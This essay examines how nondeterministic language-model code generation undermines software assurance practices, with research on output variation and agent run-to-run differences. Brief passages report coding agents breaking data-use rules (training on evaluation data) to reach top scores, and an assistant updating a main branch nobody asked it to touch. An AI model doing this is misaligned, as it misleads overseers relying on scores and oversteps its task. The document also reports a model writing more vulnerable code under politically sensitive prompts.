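# Which software assurance practices break when code is generated by a stochastic language model

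## What do deterministic build tools let engineers take for granted?

Software assurance is the work of giving grounded reasons to believe that a program does what it should. Engineers who certify flight software do it, and so do volunteers who package a text editor for Linux. Their methods differ a lot in cost, but most were developed around compilers and other build tools that return the same output for the same input. Large language models, the systems behind AI coding assistants, may well return two different programs for the same request. Some assurance practices depend on repeatable output more than others, and this section starts with an ordinary program made without a language model.

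### From source code to the user

For example, a programmer might write a small program that reads a file of customer records and prints them sorted by surname. The program starts as source code, which is text in a programming language. A compiler translates each source file into machine instructions. The program also calls routines stored elsewhere, such as a library's sorting function, so a linker joins the pieces and fills in the missing addresses. A build script runs these steps in order, and a packaging tool bundles the finished program with its version number and installation instructions. The user then downloads and installs the package. The programs that turn source code into a running program (here the compiler, the linker and the build script) are the *toolchain*. An *artifact* is a file that a build produces and somebody ships, such as the finished binary or the package.

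A tool is *deterministic* if it gives the same output whenever its declared inputs are the same. Ordinary builds often pick up undeclared inputs too, such as the clock, the time zone, the folder in which the build ran, and the order in which the disk lists its files. To make a build deterministic, developers have to remove these influences or declare them as inputs. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, from a project that promotes such builds, requires that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions be able to produce a bit-for-bit identical copy of the artifact. In practice, people check this by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit of the file changes. Many real builds fall short of this standard, but usually for reasons that a patient developer can track down.

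Engineers rely on determinism in ways they rarely think about. If a tester approves a binary and a colleague later rebuilds it from the same inputs, the approval still applies. If the output changes, some input changed, and a developer can look for it. If two strangers build the same source in the same way and get different files, one of their machines needs checking. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation, classes such deviations as suspect for this reason. Determinism doesn't ensure that the binary does only what the source code allows, because a deterministic compiler with a bug will mistranslate the same line in the same way every time.

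To judge whether the program itself is right, engineers need something to compare it with. A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do, in natural language or in a formal notation with defined meaning. For the customer program, it might be a single phrase. A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a program's observed output is correct. Often it is an expected answer that somebody typed in. For the input Zhou, Adeyemi, Lindqvist, the output should be Adeyemi, Lindqvist, Zhou. It can also be a rule. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) gives two conditions for sorting: the output is a permutation of the input (the same records, with none lost or duplicated), and it is in order. A short script can check both conditions on any file without an expected answer.

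### How a language model writes code

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words or code. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, and converts the scores into probabilities. A separate routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The dart is most likely to hit the longest piece, but it can land on any of them. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.45 at each of ten steps, sampling will pick it all ten times in only about one run out of 2,900. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different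 draw early on can change the rest of the program.

*Temperature* controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. The routine divides every score z by a number T before computing the probabilities, so token v has probability exp(z_v/T) / Σ_u exp(z_u/T), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose a model has just written the code that compares two surnames, and three continuations are possible: stop there (probability 0.6), compare first names when the surnames match (0.3), or compare customer numbers (0.1). At T = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. *Greedy decoding* is this limit, where the routine always takes the most likely token instead of drawing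 one. In theory this makes the model deterministic, but the arithmetic on real servers can still make the output vary.

One reason not everyone uses greedy decoding is the quality of its output. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reported that methods that seek the most probable text tend to produce bland or incoherent writing that repeats itself. It proposed nucleus sampling, which cuts off the long tail of improbable tokens and samples from the rest. Some such cutoff is needed because Aboulalaâ puts the tail's combined probability at perhaps 3 percent per token, which makes at least one implausible token nearly certain in a text of 500 tokens.

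A second reason is that developers who use the newest commercial models often cannot choose the temperature. Anthropic states in its *Migration guide* that its interface rejects any non-default temperature from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. OpenAI, in *Using GPT-6*, instructs developers to remove the temperature setting unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. In practice, then, a language model is a *stochastic generator*, a tool whose output for a given input is one draw from many possible outputs. Ortin (2026) therefore proposes in *SafeLLM4SE* that researchers evaluating such tools treat each output as a sample and measure the whole distribution.

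### Two programs from one prompt

A developer might give a model the prompt "sort customer records by surname" twice and get two different programs. The first compares only surnames, using a library routine that leaves ties in file order. The second breaks ties by first name. If the file lists Ruth Okafor, Per Lindqvist and Amara Okafor in that order, the first program prints Per Lindqvist, Ruth Okafor, Amara Okafor, while the second prints Per Lindqvist, Amara Okafor, Ruth Okafor.

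Both programs pass the developer's sensible tests, which use an empty file, a file already in order, and a shuffled file of customers who all have different surnames. A stricter oracle would not help much either. Even on the file with the two Okafors, both outputs satisfy the two conditions from *Djinnlang* as applied to surnames, because every record appears exactly once and the surnames are in order.

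For many uses this difference doesn't matter, but it can cause errors when the program changes partway through a job. Suppose the company mails letters to the first hundred customers on the list on Monday and to the rest on Tuesday, and somebody replaces the file-order program with the first-name program overnight. On Monday, Ruth Okafor is number 100 and gets her letter. On Tuesday, Amara Okafor is number 100 and Ruth is number 101, so Ruth gets a second letter and Amara gets none. Both programs follow every rule the developer wrote down, and the error comes from switching between them. Whether that switch can happen unnoticed depends on where in the process the model runs.

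### Author, build step, checker

With the *model as author*, the model writes the code once, the developer stores it, and ordinary tools compile it from then on. In GitHub's *Spec-driven development*, a developer describes writing an entire app as a Markdown document (plain text with light formatting) and having the assistant GitHub Copilot "compile" it into a file of Go, a conventional programming language. The developer rarely looks at the Go code, but it is stored in the project folder, and the Go tools build it like any other program. The model's random draws all happened before the build began. If the stored file holds the file-order program, every build from it yields the file-order program, because the build's inputs are the stored source, the compiler version and its settings, not the prompt. Nobody has ever required a human programmer to write the same program twice, and the toolchain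 works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the file.

With the *model as build step*, each build runs the model again to regenerate the code from a prompt or specification. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, uses the term "spec-as-source" for projects in which people edit only the specification and tools generate all the code. Carmakers already work this way, he notes, with engineers drawing control algorithms in the modelling tool Simulink, which generates C code that nobody edits by hand. A conventional generator follows fixed rules, so the build around it can stay deterministic. If a language model takes its place, the declared inputs no longer determine the output. One build may compile the file-order program and the next one the first-name program. The compiler and linker are still deterministic, but they produce different binaries because the source files differ.

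In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) used Tessl, a tool that generates one code file from each specification file. Repeated runs on the same specification gave different code, and Böckeler tried to get more repeatable results by making the specification more and more specific.

In real tools, it can be unclear whether the model is an author or a build step. CodeSpeak, a tool in alpha preview, has a build command that generates or updates code from specification files, runs tests and tries again when they fail. It skips any specification that has not changed since the last successful build, so an untouched project keeps the code the model last generated. When someone edits the specification, the model revises that code. Henniger and colleagues go further with their language Djinnlang, in which people write only formal specifications. A conventional translator turns these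 into empty code stubs and statements to prove, a language model fills them in, a verifier checks the result, and an ordinary compiler produces the executable. They regard the generated code as disposable, something to regenerate from the specification at any time.

It is unclear how many developers want to work like this. Of the three tools Böckeler tried, only Tessl was exploring spec-as-source. In *What's next for CodeSpeak*, Breslav announced the retirement of CodeSpeak's command-line tool, at least for now, after finding that people did not want to write specifications and mostly had AI agents write them.

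The two arrangements differ in when the model runs, and how close it sits to the compiler matters little. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, describes one role in which the model writes a program that transforms other programs, such as a new optimization pass (a stage of the compiler that makes code faster). If developers store that pass and ship it with the compiler, the model was an author, even though the pass now runs in every build. Good studies of this role are still scarce, according to the survey.

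With the *model as checker*, the model writes tests, reviews code or judges results. Ortin lists test generation and code review among the common uses of language models in software engineering. A checker affects what people believe about the artifact without changing its bytes. Here too, it matters when the model runs. If a model writes tests once and a developer stores them, they are ordinary code and will give the same program the same result tomorrow, although chance partly determined whether they included two customers named Okafor. A model that runs again for each release may approve the first-name program one day and object to it the next.

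### What each practice assumes

The table lists five assurance practices and the premise on which each of them rests.

| Practice | What engineers do | Premise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducible builds | Rebuild an artifact independently and compare the two copies bit by bit | The same source, environment and instructions always give the same bytes |
| Compiler validation | Run a compiler on many test programs, or prove things about it, before trusting it | The compiler applies the same rules to every program, so results on some programs are evidence about the rest |
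| Tool qualification | Collect the evidence that safety standards require before anyone may rely on a tool's output without verifying it | The tool in use behaves like the tool that the engineers assessed |
| Regression testing | Rerun stored tests after each change to a program | Behaviour that the tests do not cover stays as it was unless somebody edits the code behind it |
| Independent checking | Have a second person, program or tool examine the result | The checker does not make the same mistakes as the author |

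Only reproducible builds need byte-identical output. Compiler validation and tool qualification need only that a tool's past behaviour be a good guide to its next output. Regression testing relies on programmers seldom rewriting unrelated code, such as a working sort routine, while fixing a typo in a menu. Independent checking works without repeatability, but it requires the checker's errors to fall in different places from the author's. That was never guaranteed among humans either, since two programmers who learned sorting from the same textbook might both overlook the same case.

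## Is randomness what separates a language model from a compiler?

Hardly any programmers read the machine code a compiler produces. Some people expect that soon hardly any will read the code a language model writes from a prompt either, and they describe the model as a new kind of compiler. The usual objection is that compilers are deterministic and models aren't.

That reply conflates three properties. Determinism means only that the same declared inputs give the same output. *Semantic preservation* means that the translated program does only what the source program allows. It depends on the third property, an input language with a defined meaning, because otherwise people couldn't work out what the source allows. A C compiler has all three, more or less, and a model working from an English prompt usually has none, so it's easy to attribute the effects of one property to another.

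### What a correct compiler has to do

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, defines correctness in terms of observable behaviours. A behaviour covers what a program reads and writes during a run, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by attempting something undefined, such as dividing by zero. Let S be the source program and C the compiled program, and let P ⇓ B mean that program P can run with behaviour B. The compilation is correct if

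for every behaviour B: C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

In other words, every behaviour of the output is a behaviour the source allows. *Mechanized semantics* (2010) expresses this condition as B(S) ⊇ B(C), where B(S) and B(C) are the sets of possible behaviours of the source and compiled programs. The sets don't have to be equal, because source languages leave some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a C program evaluates the parts of an expression. Leroy also limits the condition to *safe* programs, which never go wrong. Without this limit, a compiler could not delete a division whose result is never used, because the source might fail on a zero divisor and the compiled program would not.

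The allowed behaviours of the customer program from the previous section depend on one word in its source. Suppose a programmer writes it in C++, using `std::sort` and comparing only surnames. The C++ standard doesn't specify the order of equal elements, so Ruth Okafor may come before or after Amara Okafor. LLVM's *Unspecified Behavior Randomization* describes an option in one widely used C++ library that shuffles the data before sorting, to help developers find tests that wrongly depend on that order. Google found a couple of thousand such tests. If the programmer uses `std::stable_sort` instead, Ruth must come first, because that routine keeps ties in file order.

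### Random but correct, repeatable but wrong

The formula doesn't require a compiler to produce the same C twice. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Vando imagines a compiler that picks registers (the processor's small storage slots) at random. Two builds would almost certainly give different binaries, but both would behave as the source specifies. An optional Linux kernel plugin does something similar. As Cook explains in *gcc-plugins*, it randomizes the layout of selected data structures at compile time to hinder attackers who need to know that layout. Code that refers to the fields by name works the same whatever the layout.

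*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example of the opposite case. Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate into Python a C function that takes an integer n and returns n + 1. All three gave the same Python function, which also returns n + 1. But a C `int` has a fixed size, and on most machines its largest value is 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 to that is undefined in C, so the program might wrap round to a negative number, crash or do something else. Python integers can grow without limit, so the translation returns 2,147,483,648. Trail of Bits counts this as a change in meaning that none of the models caught.

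By Leroy's definition, though, the translation is arguably fine. If the program never passes the largest integer to the function, the two versions agree. If it does, the source program isn't safe and the condition doesn't apply. The translation can still break a working system, because the original developer may have seen that a particular compiler wraps the number and relied on that behavior elsewhere. As Trail of Bits says, no model could know that from the C code alone, but neither could a human translator.

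Changing `int` to `unsigned int` gives a clearer failure. Unsigned addition in C wraps round to zero, so adding 1 to the largest 32-bit value must give 0, but the Python translation, `n + 1`, gives 4,294,967,296. A model that always returned this translation would be deterministic, but its translation would still be wrong.

| | Preserves the source's meaning | Changes the source's meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
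| **Same output every time** | An ordinary C compiler with fixed settings, on a program it translates correctly | A model that always turns C's unsigned n + 1 into Python's n + 1 |
| **Output varies** | A compiler that picks registers at random | A model that handles the wrap in some runs and forgets it in others, with different code each time |

An English prompt doesn't fit in either column, because there is no agreed set B(S) to compare the output with.

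### The case for determinism

Many engineers still treat determinism as the dividing line, and they have a good reason. *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* (Loukides, O'Reilly, 2024) quotes Kevlin Henney's description of high-level languages as a "repository of determinism". Developers need one layer that specifies exactly what the computer will do, so that they can reproduce a bug and reason about it. If each attempt at a fix produces a different program, they can't tell whether they are getting closer. Martin Fowler, quoted in a post about *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, says he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, but storing a prompt gives no such assurance.

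Ruth Okafor's duplicate letter in the previous section supports them, and even a correct compiler could cause that error. If the source uses `std::sort` and each build orders tied elements at random, Monday's and Tuesday's programs both satisfy the formula, but Ruth still gets two letters. So Vando goes too far in calling determinism completely irrelevant.

Storing the generated source code and compiling it is enough for Loukides's purpose, so the model itself doesn't have to be deterministic. He concludes that programmers must at some point stop regenerating code from the prompt.

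Ordinary toolchains aren't perfectly repeatable either. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds* lists several things that can make builds differ, including the time, the build folder, the names of the user and machine, and a temporary signing key generated for each build. Developers can remove most of these differences by setting a variable or saving a random seed, and they rarely affect what the program does. Undefined behaviour is more serious. A compiler upgrade or a new optimization setting can change what a C program does when a signed integer overflows, even if the compiler is deterministic and has no bugs.

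Trail of Bits bases its argument on both determinism and semantic preservation, but its longer example has little to do with randomness. Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting plagiarized code, crashed on a developer's machine. The developer asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself), because deep recursion can exhaust memory in Python, and rewrote the function as a loop. The crash stopped, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed.

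The problem came from two files in the developer's repository whose names differed only in capitalization, which macOS by default treats as the same name. The version-control program Git reported an error, and Vendetect passed it on with a long trace that made it look as if Vendetect itself had crashed. The recursion had never been deep enough to cause trouble.

The rewrite would have done just as much damage if it had been the same on every run. The old and new functions were both in Python, so the formula applies to them about as well as it does to a compiler. Turning recursion into a loop should preserve a function's behaviour, but this rewrite changed it.

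### What a prompt leaves open

Vando's own explanation is that programming languages have semantics and prompts don't. The 892-page Java Language Specification defines what Java code does. If a program behaves differently from the specification, the Java tools have a bug that somebody can fix. If a model returns the first-name program to a developer who wanted file order, no document shows that the model was wrong.

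A related argument applies even if the model never makes a mistake. It still has to decide what to do with the two Okafors, because the prompt doesn't cover them. Greedy decoding might settle the tie the same way every time, but the developer would still not have chosen the rule, and might not know that one was needed.

This can also look like randomness to a user. In *The other kind of nondeterminism*, Boreham (2026) had the coding assistant Claude Code fix a long list of bugs and merge each fix into the main version of the project. In about half the sessions, Claude then switched back to the main version and updated it, which Boreham hadn't asked for. In the other half, it stopped after merging. Both behaviors followed the instruction, and Boreham suspects that slight differences in context, rather than the random draw, determined which one occurred.

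A defined language can also leave some behavior unspecified, as C++ does with `std::sort`, but programmers can look up what is unspecified and use a stricter routine where it matters. They have no such reference for an English instruction like "sort customer records by surname".

A written specification helps to some extent. Leroy describes a weaker condition than the formula above, under which the output must satisfy a given specification whenever the source does. If the specification is "print a prime number", a source program that prints 7 could be compiled into one that prints 11. The behaviour would change, but the specification would still hold. The two sorting programs also behave differently, though both satisfy the permutation and ordering conditions. Henniger and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting only specifications that allow one output for each input.

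Vando's distinction is less clear in practice than it sounds. Compilers translate programs through internal languages, and *LLM Translation of Compiler Intermediate Representation* (2026) notes that GCC's internal language, GIMPLE, has no formal specification, while LLVM's is documented but has no complete formal semantics. Nobody can therefore prove that a translation between the two is equivalent to the original, whether a model or a conventional program produced it. Instead, engineers run tests and check that the result compiles.

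A defined input language isn't enough either. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, had models translate 20 small C routines directly into assembly code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models in the main comparison, succeeded in about 28 percent of attempts on an x86 server and 35 percent on an ARM laptop. Those models are long out of date and current ones would probably do much better, but a higher success rate still wouldn't guarantee that the translation preserves the program's meaning. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026) attributes the problem to how models work: they learn which tokens are likely and have no built-in step for checking meaning.

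### Building on unreliable parts

Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, thinks the objection in the title is misplaced, because engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. Garbage collectors, which free memory that a program no longer needs, run at unpredictable moments. Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, interleave their steps in an unpredictable order, and programmers coordinate them. Haldar would likewise manage the unpredictability of models with detailed specifications, tests and human review. Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, adds that structural engineers allow tolerances for what they can't measure, and that software engineers may be starting to do the same.

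Haldar is right that unpredictability alone does not disqualify a tool. But a garbage collector, whenever it runs, must not free memory that the program can still reach. With a language model, the specification and the tests have to supply that kind of rule. The Vendetect rewrite seemed successful when the only check was whether the crash had gone, but the unit tests exposed the problem. Both versions of the sorting program passed the developer's tests, so those tests would not have prevented the duplicate letter.

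*Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) distinguishes compilers from language models by whether their bugs can be fixed, rather than by randomness. The major compilers all have bugs, and very few people use formally verified ones. But when somebody reports a bug, the compiler's developers can find the faulty code, fix it and add a regression test. Eline argues that nobody can do this with a model, because nobody can locate and adjust the weights that caused a mistake. A team can correct a bad sorting routine that the model wrote, but the model may write the same routine for the next project.

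### A small edit can change the whole program

In *Preferred form of modification*, gf2p8affineqb (2026), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, describes another difference: in other tools, changes have "a predictable local effect". If a programmer adds a line to the customer program that prints today's date at the top, the sorting code stays the same. If a developer instead adds "print today's date at the top" to the prompt and regenerates the program, the model also rewrites the sorting code, and the new code may settle ties differently. Source edits can have distant effects too, such as when many files use the same constant, but programmers can usually trace them.

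*Code Roulette* (2025) reported preliminary evidence that typos, synonyms and paraphrases in a prompt change the structure of the generated code. Structure can change harmlessly, so pass rates matter more. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) summarizes results from Larbi and colleagues, who found that ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete task descriptions cut the share of tasks solved on the first attempt by 20 to 40 percent.

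Small edits to a prompt can also improve the code, as Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*. One of their tasks asks for the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network. The correct answer is twice the total road length minus the longest path. Given the full prompt, a model subtracted only the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. When the researchers deleted the line that limited each road's length to a billion, the model used the correct method. They think the limit, next to a warning about overflow, had led the model to the wrong formula.

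Researchers tested ten models on programming prompts after making the wording vaguer, removing a requirement or adding typing errors. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, about 40 programs went from wrong to right for every 100 that went from right to wrong. On the longer contest problems of LiveCodeBench, the figure was 99 for every 100, so the average score barely moved even though many individual programs changed. A team that depends on one program can therefore find a model much less steady than its average score suggests.

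Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, measure how small a harmful edit can be. For a task description t and a model M, they define

Δ(t, M) = min { d(x, t) : M fails on x },

where x ranges over variants of the description within a given scenario, d(x, t) is the distance between x and t, and failing means behaving sufficiently differently from the way M behaves on t. Averaged over many tasks, a low value means that small rewordings are enough to cause failure. They found less robustness on complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading, although the four models they tested, including Codex and Llama 2, are several generations old.

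Even words irrelevant to the task may affect the security of generated code. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases normally and in 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran 50 tasks five times for each wording, and with 250 responses per wording, that gap is only about twice its standard error. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself, but several other politically sensitive phrases also had statistically significant effects. These results come from one model from early 2025, and another language model graded the code.

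Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this problem. As Loukides points out, it can keep the output stable only while the prompt and the model stay the same, and developers edit the prompt to change the program.

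## How much does generated code vary when the prompt stays the same?

How much the code varies depends on which is compared, the programs' text, structure, test results or security flaws. Renaming a variable changes only the text, while changing `<` to `<=` hardly changes the text but may break the program.

### Four ways to compare programs

Researchers often compare the text of two programs using the longest common subsequence, the longest list of pieces that appear in both programs in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the first program gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, one program might contain the line `return sorted(customers, key=surname)` while another has `records` instead of `customers`. Splitting each line at the spaces gives three pieces, two of which match, so the lines score 0.67 even though they do the same thing.

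To compare structure, researchers turn each program into an abstract syntax tree, which is a diagram of its loops, conditions and calls. They then measure how much the trees differ. This comparison can ignore variable names and spacing. It would detect the difference between the two customer programs from the first section, because only one compares first names.

Researchers can compare test results by counting how many tests each program passes or by comparing the outputs directly. The *output equivalence rate* is the share of tests on which all the programs give the same output, whether or not that output is correct. The two customer programs have a rate of 1 on the developer's original tests, but the rate falls if someone adds a test with two customers named Okafor.

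Detecting security flaws requires other tools. A static analyser looks for suspicious patterns in the code without running it. A sanitizer adds checks that report errors, such as reading past the end of an array, while the program runs. A bounded model checker searches for inputs that would cause such errors, but it follows each loop only a fixed number of times.

### Five answers to the same problem

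In *LLM is Like a Box of Chocolates*, an early and often-cited study, Ouyang, Harman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 each of 829 programming problems five times and ran the five resulting programs on the same tests. The table gives the share of problems with no test on which all five programs agreed.

| Problem set | Problems | Default temperature | Temperature zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
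| CodeContests | 165 | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS | 500 | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.6% | 18.3% |

This measure is strict, since one differing program out of five is enough to prevent agreement on a test. Pairs of programs agreed much more often. At the default temperature, two answers to the same HumanEval problem gave the same output on 67 percent of tests on average, although their text score was only 0.41. Much of the variation in text therefore appeared harmless on these tests. But on about 40 percent of HumanEval problems, one answer passed every test and another passed none.

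Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation, but separate requests still gave different programs. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for five answers to CodeContests problems at temperature zero, the texts matched within a single request, but the text score averaged 0.61 across five separate requests. The server arithmetic mentioned in the first section can explain that difference, but the random draw can't. The more consistent answers were no more correct, since the average pass rate on CodeContests was about 15 percent at every temperature from zero to one.

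GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and these percentages say little about current models. A follow-up doesn't settle much either. Sawadogo, Sabane and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Non-Determinism of Code Generation by the GPT-3.5 Large Language Model*, gave the same model the same problems, but told it to analyse each problem and plan the steps before writing code. They reported that the share of problems without any agreement fell from 72.73 to 4.32 percent on CodeContests and from 60.40 to 9 percent on APPS. (The starting figures come from an earlier version of Ouyang's paper.)

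Ouyang's figures measure agreement between outputs, whereas the new ones come from a row about gaps in pass rates. The new results also contradict each other. Sawadogo and colleagues report an output equivalence rate of 0.99 on HumanEval, but also report that for 69 percent of problems, one answer passes every test and another passes none. Programs that nearly always give the same output can't differ that much in their pass rates. On APPS, the equivalence rate drops from 1.00 to 0.49 when they leave out errors, which suggests that about half of the agreement came from programs failing in the same way.

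A model's fixes to existing code seem to vary too. Er, İlhan and Kuran (2025), in *Analyzing the Instability of Large Language Models in Automated Bug Injection*, asked GPT-4 to repair 20 small faulty programs, three times at each of three temperatures. Despite the title, their results cover only repair. They report output equivalence rates of 0.70, 0.67 and 0.62 at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, but their tables show that these are success rates (42, 40 and 37 working fixes out of 60). A difference of five fixes could easily be chance. The more useful result is that at temperature zero, GPT-4 produced a working fix on some attempts and a broken one on others for seven of the 20 programs.

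In Ouyang's study, all five programs produced the same output on at least one test for 24 to 52 percent of problems. Er and colleagues describe the solutions to these problems as "bit-for-bit identical", which is a much stronger condition.

### Do the same security flaws come back?

In *The Illusion of Safety* (July 2026), Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues studied the security of generated C++ code by drawing three solutions from each of three models for each of 851 competitive-programming tasks. They compiled the programs with sanitizers, ran them on the available tests, and compared the results across three rounds, each with one solution per task. The share of compiled programs with a reported error ranged across rounds from 8.2 to 8.9 percent for Gemma 3, from 8.5 to 10.3 percent for Llama 3.3, and from 9.5 to 10.0 percent for Qwen 2.5 Coder. The rate for human solutions to the same tasks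 was 2.6 percent.

The rates are stable, but the flaws may not recur on the same tasks. If 9 out of 100 programs are flawed in each round, they could come from the same nine tasks every time or from 27 different tasks. Regenerating a flawed program would usually help in the second case but not in the first. Mahmud and colleagues report only the overall rates, which fit both cases. A team could use such rates to predict how many flawed programs to expect from these models, but not which programs will be flawed.

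The bounded model checker gave less stable results, with failure rates for Qwen differing by up to 7.6 percentage points between rounds. Some variation came from the checker itself. It stops analyzing a program after a time limit, so its result can depend on how busy the machine is, and two runs with the same settings gave different results for 537 of the 8,918 programs. The three models are also much weaker than current ones, and short contest programs aren't typical of commercial software.

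### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and react to the results, often over many steps. Each result affects the next step, just as each token affects the next token, so small differences can grow.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent had to add a method to `Paginator`, a class in the web framework Django. Both runs used temperature zero, and the model wrote the same first 93 tokens in each. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder and found the right place.

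In one experiment, three models were each run with two agent programs at two temperatures, ten times per set-up, on 500 real bug reports. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Runs still diverged at temperature zero, but later. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the first difference typically came at token 56 instead of token 5, and the scores varied about as much as at the higher temperature. Temperature zero also lowered the average score with one agent program from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

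Average scores hide most of the variation between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall quality score of an agent using GLM-5.1 had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100 over five runs. Yet of 32 test scenarios, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. *ORAgentBench* (2026) has similar data for planning and optimization problems. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two web development set-ups that differ only in the feedback an agent gets after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore match, and at temperature zero any difference between them is noise.

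| Study | Model | Tasks | Runs | Tasks with both passes and failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *WatchPoint* | M2.7, temperature zero | 980 | 2 | 11.5% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2, temperature 0.2 | 500 | 5 | 27% |
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 107 | 3 | 31% |
| *AgentLens* | GLM-5.1 | 32 | 5 | 50% |

The table isn't a ranking, because the tasks differ in difficulty and more runs give more chances for a mixed result. But for a team that depends on one particular program, these percentages matter more than how much the average varies.

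Some newer models seem to vary less. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on 32 web applications, Claude Fable 5's average grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, against about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and these grades are also averages.

An agent's success rate can also be steady but low. *SWE-NFI* (2026) covers agents that try to improve qualities such as speed without changing what the software does. In each of five runs, an agent using GPT-4.1 preserved the software's behaviour in 4.8 percent of tasks.

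The most detailed data on a single task come from Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They gave agents a working program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They ran each of six agent-model combinations 52 times and scored every result on a million flights the agents had not seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Scores from identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' average scores.

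Ten of the 312 runs differed from the others by breaking the rules on using data, for example by training on flights reserved for evaluation. These ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a team that kept the best result would probably have picked a program that broke the rules.

When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also retrained a finished program from scratch, its score changed by only about 0.0002. Nearly all the variation in scores therefore came from the agents writing different programs, which supports storing generated code instead of regenerating it.

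### When the model changes behind its name

All of these runs used fixed model names, but the model behind a name can change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used hosted models and couldn't tell whether the companies running them had changed anything between runs, so some of the variation they measured could come from such changes.

Part of the problem is poor record-keeping. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 published software engineering studies that used OpenAI models. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of those fully reproduced. One had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 percent of Python programs correctly, without recording which version of GPT-4 it used. Angermeir and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times with a version from June 2023 and got success rates mostly between 45.6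 and 55.3 percent. Even the best rerun was about 24 points below the original result, a much bigger difference than the reruns showed among themselves. The model version may not explain all of it, because they also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs.

Providers also change models without telling anyone. To detect this, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token. Some providers return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. These numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers collect several samples from each of two periods and average them. If a_i and b_i are the averages for token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens, they compute

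S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|.

The method then shuffles the samples between the periods many times and recalculates S each time. If the real S is larger than almost all the shuffled values, the model has probably changed. In tests on small models, the method could detect one additional training step.

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the models. Thirty-four of the changes were in models whose weights anyone can download. A developer who publishes weights can't alter the copies people already have, so the companies hosting the models were probably responsible. They may have switched to a compressed version, updated their software or moved to different hardware, but the test can't distinguish between these causes. The test also requires the provider to return probabilities, which was true of 23 percent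 of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only ordinary answers. It uses prompts for which a tiny change in the model noticeably shifts the output, and the paper demonstrates it on 131 hosted models.

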